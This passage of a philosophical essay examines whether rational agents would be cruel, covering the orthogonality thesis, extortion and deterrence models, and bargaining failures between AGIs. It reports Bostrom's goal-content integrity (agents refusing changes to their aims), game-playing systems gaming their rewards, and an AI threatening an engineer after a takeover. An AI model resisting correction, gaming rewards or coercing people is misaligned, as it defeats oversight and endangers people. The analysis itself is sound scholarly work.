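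The weak step is the move from needing freedom to claiming a right to it. The emperor can want very much to stay free without thinking anyone owes him his freedom. If an escaped prisoner stabs him, the emperor will wish it had not happened, but he need not think the prisoner has wronged him.

Street's critics more often accept that the emperor is possible and object to what she concludes about him. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, defended moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. He found it more plausible than its rivals because he thought only realism supports the conviction that torture is wrong always and everywhere. Street questions how realists could know such truths, since evolution shaped our moral faculties through a complex and messy process with no evident connection to those truths.

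She also tries to make her conclusion about the emperor less repugnant. Probably no real person has beliefs and values in such perfect harmony, and if we could imagine in full and vivid detail someone who did, his reasons might seem less strange. Even if he has a reason to torture, we don't share it. We can condemn him, and we would have the right to stop him.

These replies help with the philosophical objection more than with forecasting. No human being is perfectly coherent, but people might one day build agents that are, or alter themselves to remove their inner conflicts. And a right to stop the emperor doesn't protect anyone if he is stronger.

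Another worry about Street's view is that we and the emperor might not be disagreeing, since each of us might only be reporting what follows from our own values. *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents* (Barros 2019), a doctoral thesis that largely endorses Street's theory, answers this worry with a theory from the philosophy of language called non-indexical contextualism. On this theory, one person can affirm and another deny the same claim, even though the truth of what each says depends on the speaker's own standpoint. Barros also suspects that people care more about getting a definite answer to what they ought to do than about everyone getting the same answer, but admits that the evidence neither supports nor refutes this.

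A realist might instead deny that the emperor knows everything he is supposed to know. Perhaps fully understanding someone's agony means representing it as it feels from the inside. If the emperor took pleasure in the agony while representing it this way, his pleasure would make the represented experience less awful than the victim's, and so inaccurate. If so, every sadist fails to understand something about his victims. But he may not need that understanding, since he can learn which treatment hurts most, and how long a victim can bear it, by watching faces and listening to screams.

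### Reasons he fails to see

Realists such as Parfit hold that the emperor has a reason to stop, even though nothing he wants would lead him to see it. In their view, the fact that an act would cause agony counts against it, no matter who does it. On this account, the emperor can reason well in other respects but fails to recognize a crucial reason.

Even if the realists are right, the emperor will spare the prisoner only if he comes to believe that he has this reason, the belief motivates him, and the motive is stronger than his wish to hurt. He may never believe it, because working out what he ought to do doesn't help him hurt anyone. He may believe it but feel no more bound by it than an atheist feels bound by the rules of a religion he has studied. Or he may feel some reluctance and go ahead anyway. He burns the prisoner in all three cases, though realists can fairly call him irrational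 in the substantive sense.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to avoid this dispute by making a claim about intelligence instead of rationality. His orthogonality thesis, proposed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final aim. By intelligence he meant roughly “skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general”. Gibbard's emperor and Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays can both be highly intelligent in this sense, even if they are not fully rational.

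Hume's theory supports the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate people by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might even have a mind so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

Bostrom qualified this view. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated aim. A mind that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid is unlikely to stay intelligent for long. He also stressed that just because an intelligent agent could have a certain aim does not mean it would be easy to build one that does.

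In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong accepts that the thesis is false if taken literally, and defends a narrower version. He excludes aims that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and aims so complex that the agent could hardly function, such as one that takes twenty years to check. Wanting others to suffer fits neither exclusion, because it doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence and is simple enough for humans to have.

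Armstrong's main argument is that denying his version requires very strong claims. Someone who denies that a brilliant sadist is possible would have to hold that no evolutionary pressure or form of training could produce one, and that a highly motivated society with huge resources would fail to build one even with a million years to try.

The theory of ideal agents also makes the thesis plausible. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that is better than any other, up to a finite constant, at obtaining whatever reward it is given. It is incomputable, so nobody could run it, but it shows how prediction can be separate from valuation. An agent that can predict exactly who will be hurt, and how badly, could use those predictions to minimize suffering or to maximize it.

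Armstrong's examples from real life are weaker evidence. He notes that eminent scientists have ranged from the humanitarian, such as Darwin, to the vindictive, such as Newton. Among the few who behaved in a genuinely evil way, he lists Shirō Ishii, who ran the Japanese army unit that experimented on prisoners during the Second World War. But a handful of famous cases can't show that intelligence and kindness are unrelated in general. Ishii's record also doesn't establish that he was a sadist, because someone who wanted data about disease and did not care about the prisoners could have done the same things. Armstrong's point that many people used to enjoy public torture and executions is more relevant to sadism, although some of those spectators may have come to see justice done.

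### Moral understanding without moral motivation

Some critics think that a mind better than ours at every other kind of reasoning would also be better at moral reasoning. Müller and Cannon argue that if humans can ask whether their aims are sensible, a superintelligence (an AI system vastly more intelligent than any human) could too. Presumably it would then see that making paperclips forever is pointless. Railton cites evidence that intelligence and moral thinking are connected, including the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. He suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and to its other features may depend on each other.

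Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that these critics confuse moral reasoning with final aims. The orthogonality thesis is only that intelligence is independent of final aims. A superintelligence might give the best available answers to moral questions, and write excellent papers on ethics, without caring about the answers. It might also be able to reconsider its final aim but have no motive to do so. If it wants only paperclips, it will change that aim only when the change would produce more paperclips, which would rarely happen.

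This seems right about moral knowledge. It is less clear that it answers Railton, whose suggestion is about how minds develop. If an agent could learn to understand people well only by coming to care about them, it could not do so while remaining indifferent or cruel. Railton claims only that intelligence and morality may be hard to separate, not that intelligence without morality is impossible. Dung agrees that refuting the orthogonality thesis would mean showing that certain abilities require certain aims.

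Dung cites reinforcement learning as evidence against this. Designers train a system by rewarding it for some results and not others, and they can train systems to pursue almost any reward they specify. Some game-playing systems learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as its designers intended. Their skill did not lead them towards the aim people had in mind. However, playing one game well requires a narrow set of abilities, and Dung leaves open whether designers could use such varied rewards to train a system for the full range of complex real-world tasks.

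Häggström offers a more philosophical reason to expect a superintelligence to be moral. He combines moral realism with the claim that we can know moral truths and with internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is necessarily motivated to avoid it. If all three are true, a superintelligence would know which acts are wrong and be motivated to avoid them. According to a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of metaethicists accept or lean towards realism, and about 41% internalism. Dung adds that realists seem more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer philosophers may hold both views than these figures suggest.

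Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a real moral judgement. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and be completely unmoved by it. Internalists don't usually deny that she could exist, but they think she doesn't really judge anything to be wrong when she uses the word, because a real moral judgement would motivate her. A superintelligence could likewise say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and internalists would conclude only that it had not made a sincere moral judgement, which Dung calls “not comforting”.

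Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgement motivates only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other motives can override the motivation it provides. On that view, someone who sincerely judges cruelty to be wrong may still be cruel.

### Why rational agents protect their aims

The argument so far shows only that better reasoning need not remove a cruel aim. Bostrom also gives a reason to think better reasoning could make such an aim more secure. An agent is more likely to achieve its present aims if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent them from changing. He calls this goal-content integrity. It applies only to final aims, because an intelligent agent will readily change its plans and lesser goals when it learns something new.

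Suppose someone offers the ideally coherent Caligula a drug that would make him compassionate. He expects to torment 1,000 more people if he refuses and none if he accepts. He knows that he would be glad afterwards to have taken it. But he chooses by his current aim, which the drug would defeat, so he refuses. For the same reason, a kind ruler would refuse a drug that would make her cruel.

An agent that is better at foreseeing consequences will notice more things that could change its aims. The emperor might realise that spending time with a gentle friend would soften him, and send the friend away. Bostrom thinks preserving one's aims is in a sense even more fundamental than survival, particularly for software that can copy itself. On this view, the emperor would rather die and leave the throne to an heir who shared his aim than live on as a kind man.

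This reasoning protects an aim only if the agent wants it fulfilled for its own sake. Someone whose final aim is enjoyment might hurt people because he enjoys nothing else. He would lose nothing by taking a drug that gave him the same pleasure from gardening, and he would gain if it also kept him out of prison. Clinicians who define sadism by the pleasure it brings would count both him and the emperor as sadists, if the emperor enjoys what he does, but only the emperor has a reason to refuse the drug.

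Bostrom also lists circumstances in which a rational agent might change its own final aims, such as when doing so would win the trust of others who can inspect its motives. For example, the emperor might make keeping his treaties a final aim if his neighbours would then leave him in peace. That would limit where he could be cruel without removing his desire for cruelty. Giving up that desire altogether would rarely help him cause more suffering, but he might weaken it if his neighbours would otherwise destroy him.

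Bostrom notes that an agent might also change its aims to satisfy or frustrate other people's wishes about them. A spiteful agent could therefore make itself crueller because its rivals wanted it to be kind. Some agents also have desires about what they want. A man who enjoys humiliating others may want even more to become compassionate, and better planning would then help him change. An agent may also drop part of an aim that takes up memory and will almost never matter, such as a wish to torment an extinct animal.

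### What the thesis does not predict

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not how many will be cruel. Statisticians call uncorrelated variables "orthogonal", but the thesis Bostrom and Armstrong defend doesn't require intelligence and final aims to be uncorrelated. It could be true even if every highly intelligent agent that ever exists is kind, as long as a highly intelligent sadist is possible.

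Predicting what agents will want requires knowing where they come from. Bostrom suggests predicting an AI system's aims from what its designers want and how good they are at giving it those aims. A digital copy of a person's brain might inherit that person's motives, including any cruelty. Armstrong expects designers to aim at a small range of goals. He thinks the thesis matters to them mainly as a warning that they cannot rely on intelligence alone to make a system good.

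Bostrom also thinks it would be easier to build a system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one with human-like values. Sadism may be harder to produce by accident than such a goal, because a sadist needs some way to tell which beings can suffer. This somewhat supports Brauner and Grosse-Holz's view that unintended aims would seldom be cruel.

Hume thought in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) that wholly disinterested malice had perhaps never existed in anyone. He attributed this to human nature, including people's sympathy for one another, rather than to their ability to reason. A follower of Hume can therefore be as hopeful about people as the optimists are, but has less reason to be hopeful about minds built differently.

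Human aims are also less fixed than those of the imagined emperor. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. People also have inconsistent aims and sometimes try to make them more coherent. A cruel man may become gentler without having planned the change or tried to prevent it.

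Dung suggests two ways to reconcile this with the argument that rational agents protect their aims. Perhaps the only truly final aims people have are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. Or perhaps intelligence and final aims are independent in AI systems but not in people. If only basic drives are final, a person could more easily lose a taste for cruelty that he picked up while satisfying other drives than one that is itself a basic drive.

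People also have little direct control over their desires. A cruel man who wants to stay cruel can avoid certain friends and books, but he can't stop himself from changing as he gets older or falls in love. If technology let him edit his motives, he could prevent those changes.

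## The view that reason makes suffering a more useful tool

A better planner will notice more opportunities to get what it wants by hurting people, and will make fewer mistakes when it acts on those opportunities. On this view, more rational agents are dangerous because of their skill, and can cause a great deal of suffering without malice.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes how this could happen between AI systems. Two systems with different goals might fail to agree on a compromise, and each might then use the tactic of creating outcomes that are very bad by the other's standards. Both would end up worse off than if they had compromised, but rational people also go to war when a compromise would leave both sides better off.

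### Coercion

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann imagines that Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and $500 of her own. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

Suppose Alice is certain to press the button if Bob refuses, and let *p* be the probability that he pays. She gains $1,000 with probability *p* and loses $500 with probability 1 − *p*. The threat is worth making if 1,000*p* is greater than 500(1 − *p*), that is, if *p* is above one third. Alice can therefore expect to profit even if Bob will probably refuse.

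Bob loses $1,000 if he pays. If he refuses, he loses $10,000 or nothing, depending on whether Alice presses the button. If he cares only about this one encounter, he should pay whenever he thinks she is more than 10% likely to press it.

Baumann then gives Bob a button of his own, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's. If Bob is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. She should make the threat only if the chance that Bob will pay is above 2,500/3,500, or about 71%.

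The chance that the victim pays must be greater than the threatener's loss divided by the sum of that loss and the demand. With a demand of $1,000, this gives the following results.

| Situation | Alice's loss if she presses | Chance of payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harming Bob has become very cheap | $10 | 1% |
| The original example | $500 | 33% |
| Bob has a counterthreat | $2,500 | 71% |
| The button also ruins Alice | $10,000 | 91% |

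Threats are most worrying when harm is very cheap. If Alice threatened 100 people and only two of them paid, she would collect $2,000, spend $980 ruining the other 98, and still be $1,020 ahead. If technology makes it cheaper to hurt people, threats could become worthwhile even when almost all of them fail, and the threatener would have to carry out the failed ones to keep future threats believable.

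Cheap harm isn't enough by itself. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann suggests that extortion works well only if three conditions hold:

- The threatener stands to gain more than it could lose. In the original example, Alice could gain $1,000 and lose $500.
- The victim would lose less by paying than he would save by avoiding the threatened harm. Bob would lose $1,000 by paying and would keep $9,000 that he would otherwise lose.
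- The threat would hurt the victim more than the threatener. Bob would lose 20 times as much as Alice.

Baumann thinks a single unfavourable condition can make extortion impractical. During the Cold War, either superpower could have done enormous damage to the other, but demanding money under threat of a nuclear attack would have made little sense, because the other side could retaliate.

Alice could demand $9,000 and gain more if Bob pays, but he would have little reason to pay because he would be nearly ruined either way. She could threaten something worse to give him more reason to pay, but that threat would usually cost her more to carry out. Baumann therefore doubts that a threatener would always choose the largest possible threat.

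An extortionist can also choose a victim whose suffering would put more pressure on her target. If he cares more about his horse than his money, she can threaten the horse. If he cannot bear strangers suffering, she can threaten strangers, even though she has no quarrel with them and they have nothing she wants. Compassion therefore gives an extortionist more ways to pressure someone, which should trouble people who hope that future agents will be compassionate. Baumann notes that spreading one's values makes extortionists more likely to target them.

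However, threats against widely shared values are also risky for Alice. Many powerful agents may object to strangers suffering and could join forces against her, and she might object to it herself. An extortionist does best by threatening something that matters enormously to one victim and hardly at all to anyone else who could retaliate. Bob can make this harder by hiding what he cares about.

### Making a threat believable

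So far we have assumed that Alice will press the button if Bob refuses. But once he has refused, pressing it would cost her $500 and gain her nothing. If she then considers only her future benefit, she won't press it, and if Bob knows this, he will ignore the threat. This is the commitment problem. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, includes it in the definition of a true threat, which must be worse for the threatener to carry out than not to.

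Better reasoning can therefore make threats less believable. To solve the problem, Alice has to change what she will do after Bob refuses, or what he thinks she will do. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, listed four main techniques:

- *Binding oneself.* Alice could connect the button to a timer that only Bob's payment will stop.
- *Putting up a forfeit.* She could give a friend $600 to keep if Bob refuses and she fails to press the button. Pressing it would then lose her $500 and not pressing it would lose her $600, so she would press it.
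- *Confusing the victim about what would be rational.* Bob may pay if he can't tell whether she has some hidden reason to press the button.
- *Seeming irrational, or being irrational.* Ellsberg's example of someone who really was irrational is Hitler.

Anger can also make a threat believable, and *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) reports experimental support for a model in which it does. A calm planner could get a similar result with a timer or a forfeit. She could also show that she is serious by carrying out part of the threat, such as destroying $500 of Bob's money. If she expects to threaten many other people, she may have good reason to press the button after Bob refuses, because backing down would teach the others to refuse too.

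These techniques aren't always available. If Alice could hurt Bob only long after their dispute was over, she would struggle to prove now that she would still do it. In Baumann's example, an AI system threatens that unless an engineer connects it to the internet, it will kill him after it takes over the world. It is unclear how the system could commit itself to this, because it would gain nothing by killing him once it had taken over.

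Bob can make commitments too. He might announce publicly that he never pays, so that paying would damage his reputation. Governments do this when they refuse to pay ransoms. A government that values a kidnapped journalist's life at far more than the $1 million demanded may still refuse, because paying would encourage other groups to take hostages. Similarly, if Bob expects that paying Alice $1,000 will lead to five more demands of the same size, paying costs him $6,000 in total, and he should refuse unless he thinks the chance that she will press the button is above 60%.

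It is therefore unclear whether smarter agents would make more threats. Baumann sees no obvious solution even if Alice and Bob could predict each other perfectly. Alice might foresee that Bob will refuse and so never threaten him, or Bob might foresee that she is committed to her threat and pay. Being the better predictor could even be a disadvantage. If Alice can read Bob's mind but he can't read hers, he can decide never to pay, and she will know he means it. But Baumann suspects that a superintelligence could make most unprepared people give in, perhaps by persuading them in ways nobody foresaw.

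An agent's theory of rational choice also matters. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its act will cause, so Alice might be unable to commit to pressing the button. Under other theories, she also considers what her choice implies about the choices of agents who reason as she does. If she expects them to extort her if she extorts Bob, she may have a strong reason not to extort him.

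A threat can work without hurting anyone. The lecture notes *Credible commitments* point out that a threat is a burden to the person who makes it when it fails, whereas a promise is a burden when it succeeds. A planner who could perfectly predict how victims would respond would threaten only those who would give in. If planners chose victims this way, most of the suffering from coercion would come from mistakes about who would give in and from situations in which giving in is impossible. Baumann describes one such situation, a "threat auction", in which several extortionists threaten the same victim, who can't satisfy them all. He tentatively expects these auctions to be rare, because a victim who faces many demands has more reason to refuse everyone.

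### Deterrence

A state that punishes crime also makes threats, but to many people at once, most of whom it will never catch. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from other uses of his time. His expected loss depends on the probability and severity of punishment. If he is neutral about risk, he multiplies the two. A 10% chance of a punishment of 100 is then as bad for him as a 50% chance of a punishment of 20, because the expected penalty is 10 in both cases.

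Convicting half of all offenders costs the state more than convicting a tenth, because it takes many more police and courts. If 1,000 people offend under either policy, the state can punish 500 of them at 20 each or 100 of them at 100 each. The punishments add up to 10,000 both times, but the harsher policy saves money on detection. The state could save even more by convicting 1% of offenders and punishing them at 1,000 each. Becker concluded that, if offenders are risk-neutral, society loses least when the probability of punishment is close to zero and its severity is correspondingly high. He thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals and punished them harshly.

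For each form of punishment, Becker also compared the loss to society as a whole, including the offender, with the loss to the offender alone. Fines cause society almost no loss, because someone else receives the money. Prisons cause society a much larger loss than they cause the prisoner, because they need guards and buildings. With torture the two losses are nearly equal, so almost the entire loss falls on the victim. Becker included the victim's loss in his total, but a ruler who ignored it would count almost no loss from torture.

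Becker gave several reasons why the best policy might be less extreme. People who like taking risks respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity, and studies of American crime data suggested that most offenders were risk-takers. Juries may refuse to convict if they think the punishment is too harsh. Better detection also reduces the need for severity, which Becker thought might explain why punishments became milder as police technology improved. If he was right, a ruler who could detect nearly every offence would have much less use for torture than one who rarely caught anybody.

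Research on real offenders also gives little support to rare, harsh punishment. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, concludes from a large literature that people's behaviour depends most on how certain they think punishment is. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, narrows this to the certainty of being caught. He picks out five studies of prison sentences that he finds convincing:

- In California, a third serious felony could bring a sentence of 25 years or more. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who already had two such convictions with similar people who had been tried for a second but convicted of something less serious. The first group had arrest rates about 20% lower, but the benefit was probably far smaller than the expense of imprisoning people for so long.
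- In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors began seeking much longer sentences for gun crimes. Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent deterrent effect.
- In Florida, punishments become much more severe when offenders turn 18. Lee and McCrary looked for a sudden fall in offending at that age and found a tiny one that could easily have been chance.
- Hjalmarsson found that young men thought they were 5.2 percentage points more likely to go to jail for stealing a car once they were legally adults. She found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.
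- Weisburd and colleagues ran an experiment on people who had not paid court fines. The threat of even a short time in jail was very effective when it was immediate and almost certain.

Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence deters little crime, if any, and that the case for very long sentences must rest on retribution. But he finds good evidence that police on the streets prevent crime. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply, while crimes such as fraud, which depend less on whether police are visible, rose less. In a later American experiment, doubling police patrols in high-crime areas reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%.

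These findings may not apply to more rational targets. The US Department of Justice's Office of Justice Programs says that harsher punishments are ineffective partly because criminals know little about the punishment for a particular crime. In *Who is Afraid of the Stick?*, Engel and Nagin list three other explanations researchers have offered for why certainty of punishment deters crime more than severity does. Criminals may enjoy risk, care mainly about the present, or fear the stigma of being caught. A patient agent that knew every penalty and didn't care about stigma might respond to severity much more than people do.

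Some laboratory evidence supports this. Friesen (2012), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, found that increasing the severity of a penalty deterred people more than an equivalent increase in its probability. In an experiment by Engel and Nagin that excluded the effects of stigma and impatience, severity had more effect on participants who disliked risk. Experiments like these can't impose penalties as harsh as prison, so they provide little evidence about how people respond to very severe punishments. But the results make it harder to assume that rare, harsh punishment would also fail to deter agents who planned carefully.

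Jeremy Bentham made a different argument for restraint. He held that all punishment is an evil in itself because it hurts someone. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he argued that a punishment should outweigh what the offender gains from the offence, but be no greater than needed to prevent it. If 20 lashes deter as many thieves as 100 do, the other 80 add suffering without deterring anyone else. He also wanted worse crimes to carry worse punishments, because a thief who already faces being tortured to death has nothing more to fear from killing a witness.

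Even a punishment that deters can be excessive, because deterring the last few offenders may do more harm than their crimes would. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, argued that the right level of punishment depends on the net cost of changing enforcement so that one more crime occurs. If a theft does 100 of damage, but preventing it would mean spending another 150 on police and punishment, it is better to let the theft happen.

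Bentham's rule has less force for a ruler who doesn't care about the people he punishes. Such a ruler has no reason to spare a thief the extra 80 lashes unless they take up his soldiers' time, provoke a revolt or encourage thieves to kill witnesses. The less trouble extra punishment causes him, the more of it he is willing to impose for a small gain in deterrence.

### Signaling

A gang leader may have a thief beaten in public so that rival gangs see what he is prepared to do. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that future dictators may punish rulebreakers far too severely if this lets them display their power.

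Onlookers learn something about a person from his cruel act only if a different kind of person would not have done it. If every gang leader has thieves beaten, rival gangs learn nothing about a leader from one more beating. A leader who wants to seem unusually ruthless must then do something worse, and worse again if others copy him. Punishment meant to deter does not need to become harsher once nobody risks it, but a contest to seem the most ruthless has no such limit, although it may eventually take more resources than the leaders can spare.

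Cruelty can also show loyalty. If a gang orders a recruit to shoot a prisoner, an undercover police officer will probably refuse, so obedience is evidence that the recruit is not an officer. The killing also makes it hard for him to leave, because the police will be looking for him. People can prove that they are rich or brave in many ways without hurting anyone, but it is harder to prove a willingness to hurt people without hurting them.

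The same act may drive away people whom the signaler needs. Baumann notes that carrying out a threat can make others fear or respect the threatener and take his future threats more seriously, but it also shows that he is uncooperative. His victims will not want to trade with him, and others may avoid him too. Suppose a warlord has ten neighbours. After he burns a village, three of them start paying him tribute worth 2 each, but the other seven stop trade worth 1 each. He gains 6 and loses 7, so burning the village was a mistake. If only four of those seven had been trading with him, he would have come out 2 ahead.

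Displays of cruelty are therefore most useful to agents who get what they want mainly through fear. Baumann's examples are members of the mafia, who may gain authority by carrying out threats, and school bullies, who may gain status. He expects such displays to usually harm the threatener's interests, but he calls this "far from clear" and offers no data.

An agent can reduce the damage to its reputation by hurting only people who attacked it first. Baumann suggests that people accept retaliation more readily than extortion because the possibility of retaliation encourages cooperation, which benefits almost everyone, whereas the possibility of extortion makes most people worse off. A warlord who burns only the villages of raiders shows his neighbours that attacking him is dangerous and trading with him is safe. If he burns villages at random, they learn that staying peaceful will not protect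 them, and they may attack him first.

### How calculated cruelty differs from sadism

Alice wants the money and would rather never press the button, whereas a sadist in her position would be happy to press it. He has no commitment problem, because everyone can believe that he will carry out his threat. But like the sadistic interrogator, he would have difficulty persuading Bob that giving in will help. He may also prefer Bob to refuse, and could demand $9,999 to make sure of it.

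The law of blackmail sometimes depends on a similar difference. Elhauge (2016) argues in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* that a threat to do something lawful is unlawfully coercive only if it is contrived, meaning that the person would not do it if threats were impossible. Alice's threat is contrived because she would never spend $500 on ruining Bob if she had no way to demand money from him. The sadist would press the button anyway, so what he tells Bob is closer to a warning.

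A calculating agent also stops inflicting suffering when more of it would no longer benefit him. Suppose a ruler flogs captured raiders, and each set of ten lashes causes him as much trouble as one raid. The first set prevents five raids, the second prevents two more, and the third would prevent half a raid on average. After subtracting his trouble, he gains the equivalent of four raids from the first set and one from the second, but would lose half a raid on the third, so he stops at 20 lashes. A sadist might continue because he wants the captives to suffer more.

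The ruler stops because of the trouble to himself, not because of the captive's pain. If a machine could do the flogging with no trouble to him, he would order the third set of lashes and keep adding more as long as they prevented any raids. With methods that took very little trouble, he could end up hurting each captive more than an easily bored sadist would.

The sadist and the extortionist would also choose different victims. A sadist may be satisfied with people nobody will miss, and may prefer them because they are safer to hurt. An extortionist usually has no use for such people. He would rather have a rich man's daughter, and he would want to know what her father fears most before deciding what to do to her.

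## The view that rational agents would find cheaper means than suffering

If Bob refuses to pay and Alice presses her button, both end up worse off than if he had paid. She can profit from his belief that she would ruin him, but seldom from ruining him. Some writers on conflict therefore distinguish threatening suffering, which can be useful, from inflicting it, which is usually a waste. They expect very capable agents to foresee the waste and reach a deal instead.

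### Why both sides should prefer a deal

The political scientist James Fearon developed the best-known version of this argument for wars between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asked why rational leaders ever fight when both sides know they will suffer losses.

Suppose two states are contesting 100 units of territory. Each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each would suffer losses worth 20 units from fighting. Each can then expect 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 units from a war. Both would do better by agreeing to any split that gives each more than 30, which in whole units means anything from 31–69 to 69–31.

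A deal is still possible when one state is stronger, though the terms change. If the first state would win 80% of the time, it can expect 60 from a war and its opponent can expect nothing, so both would prefer a 70–30 split. The range of acceptable deals is as wide as the two sides' combined costs, which are 40 in both examples, so the range grows as war becomes more destructive.

Torture can be wasteful in the same way. If an hour of pain is sure to make a captive reveal where the grain is, he and his interrogator would both be better off if he revealed it at the start.

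Fearon assumed that neither side enjoys fighting for its own sake, and that neither would prefer an even chance of winning everything to a guaranteed half. He also set aside wars in which leaders take the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. That exclusion matters here because bargainers have reason to avoid only the harms they care about. Two warlords who don't care about the villagers living between them could avoid a war by dividing up the villages, and then treat the villagers as badly as before.

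### Why bargaining still fails

One of Fearon's explanations is that each side has private information and a motive to bluff. Suppose the first state thinks its opponent is equally likely to be tough, and would lose only 5 by fighting, or weak, and would lose 45. With even odds of victory, a tough opponent expects 45 from a war and a weak one expects 5.

If the first state demands 54 units, either opponent will accept the remaining 46. If it demands 94, a weak opponent will accept the remaining 6 but a tough one will fight. The larger demand gives the first state 94 half the time and 30 the other half, for an average of 62. That is better than a guaranteed 54, so a rational state makes the larger demand and runs a 50% risk of war.

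It could ask its opponent how tough it is, but a weak opponent would lie to get 46 instead of 6. Fearon found this problem in the crisis that led to the First World War. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight, since their secretary of state had already predicted “some blustering in St. Petersburg”. A state can make a warning more convincing by mobilising troops, which a weak state might not dare to do, but mobilising can bring war closer.

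States also have reasons to hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence about the forces on both sides. But a state that explains to its enemy why its plan of attack will work may spoil the plan.

Another explanation is that the parties can't rely on each other's promises. Suppose the two states are equally strong today, but next year the second will be able to win 90% of the time. The first state would then expect −10 from a war, so it would do better to accept nothing than to fight. The second state would gladly promise today to leave it 40 units permanently, but would have no reason to keep that promise next year. The first state may therefore attack now, while it can still expect 30 from a war.

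Fearon also considered whether wars happen because some stakes, such as a throne, cannot be divided, but found this explanation less convincing. One side can usually compensate the other with money or concessions elsewhere, and if not, they can draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. However, a lottery also depends on a reliable promise, because the loser may decide to fight after all.

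In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) replied that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. States with secrets and reasons to bluff often settle anyway. Gartzke compared explaining why a particular dispute ended in war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

### What greater intelligence would cure

The series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) applies Fearon's argument to AGIs, AI systems with broadly human or greater abilities. In one part, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton explains how such systems might overcome both secrecy and broken promises.

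If a tough opponent can prove its toughness, it will do so to get better terms. An opponent that offers no proof is then presumably weak, so the other side knows what to demand and neither has to fight. Offering proof is riskier if it would also expose a secret weapon. Clifton suggests that two AI systems could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report only what the systems need to know to reach a bargain. To make a treaty reliable, the systems could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry it out.

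These solutions depend on being able to verify things, which is different from being good at reasoning. Two brilliant negotiators who can't check each other's claims still have reason to bluff. Clifton also gives three reasons why even AGIs might fail:

- A system that takes time to make itself transparent might fall dangerously behind its rivals.
- AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another or design trustworthy successors.
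- The willingness of a very complex civilisation to fight might be impossible to establish without expensive simulations.

Partial progress could make matters worse, since an agent that can make more believable threats may make more of them. The problems may also be worse when only one side becomes more capable. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that failures of information and commitment are especially likely between AI systems and humans, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and humans can't easily understand how the systems work.

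### Fines, inspections and refusing to pay

When a bargain is possible, an agent can often achieve the same end as inflicting suffering with fewer resources. Suppose that a captured raider would give up 12 sheep to avoid a flogging, and that the ruler values the effort of flogging him at one sheep. A fine of 11 sheep deters raiders almost as well and leaves the ruler 12 sheep better off than a flogging would. This illustrates Becker's point that a fine transfers to someone else what a flogging destroys. A fine doesn't work if the raider has no sheep or the ruler cannot collect them.

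Inspections can replace some of the violence that comes from distrust. If the declining state can see its neighbour's new weapons as soon as construction starts, it can wait to respond until the neighbour breaks its promise, instead of attacking in advance. The neighbour could also hand over a border fortress today, so that the declining state has to rely less on what the neighbour does next year.

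The target of a threat can also adopt a policy of never giving in. In Baumann's example, Alice expects to gain from extortion only if the chance of payment is above one third. If more than two thirds of possible victims always refuse, and Alice can't tell who they are, she has no reason to threaten anyone, including those who would have paid.

Most agents would benefit from a norm of refusing extortion if they didn't know whether they would be extortionists or victims. But according to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, each has an incentive to leave the resisting to others. If Alice threatens to press a button that would lose Bob $10,000, everyone shares the benefit of his refusal, but he alone loses money if she presses it. A policy of refusal makes threats rarer, but extortionists may still make some because they don't know about the policy or have already committed themselves, and those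 threats are more likely to be carried out and cause suffering. Someone who always gives in may face many threats and see none of them carried out.

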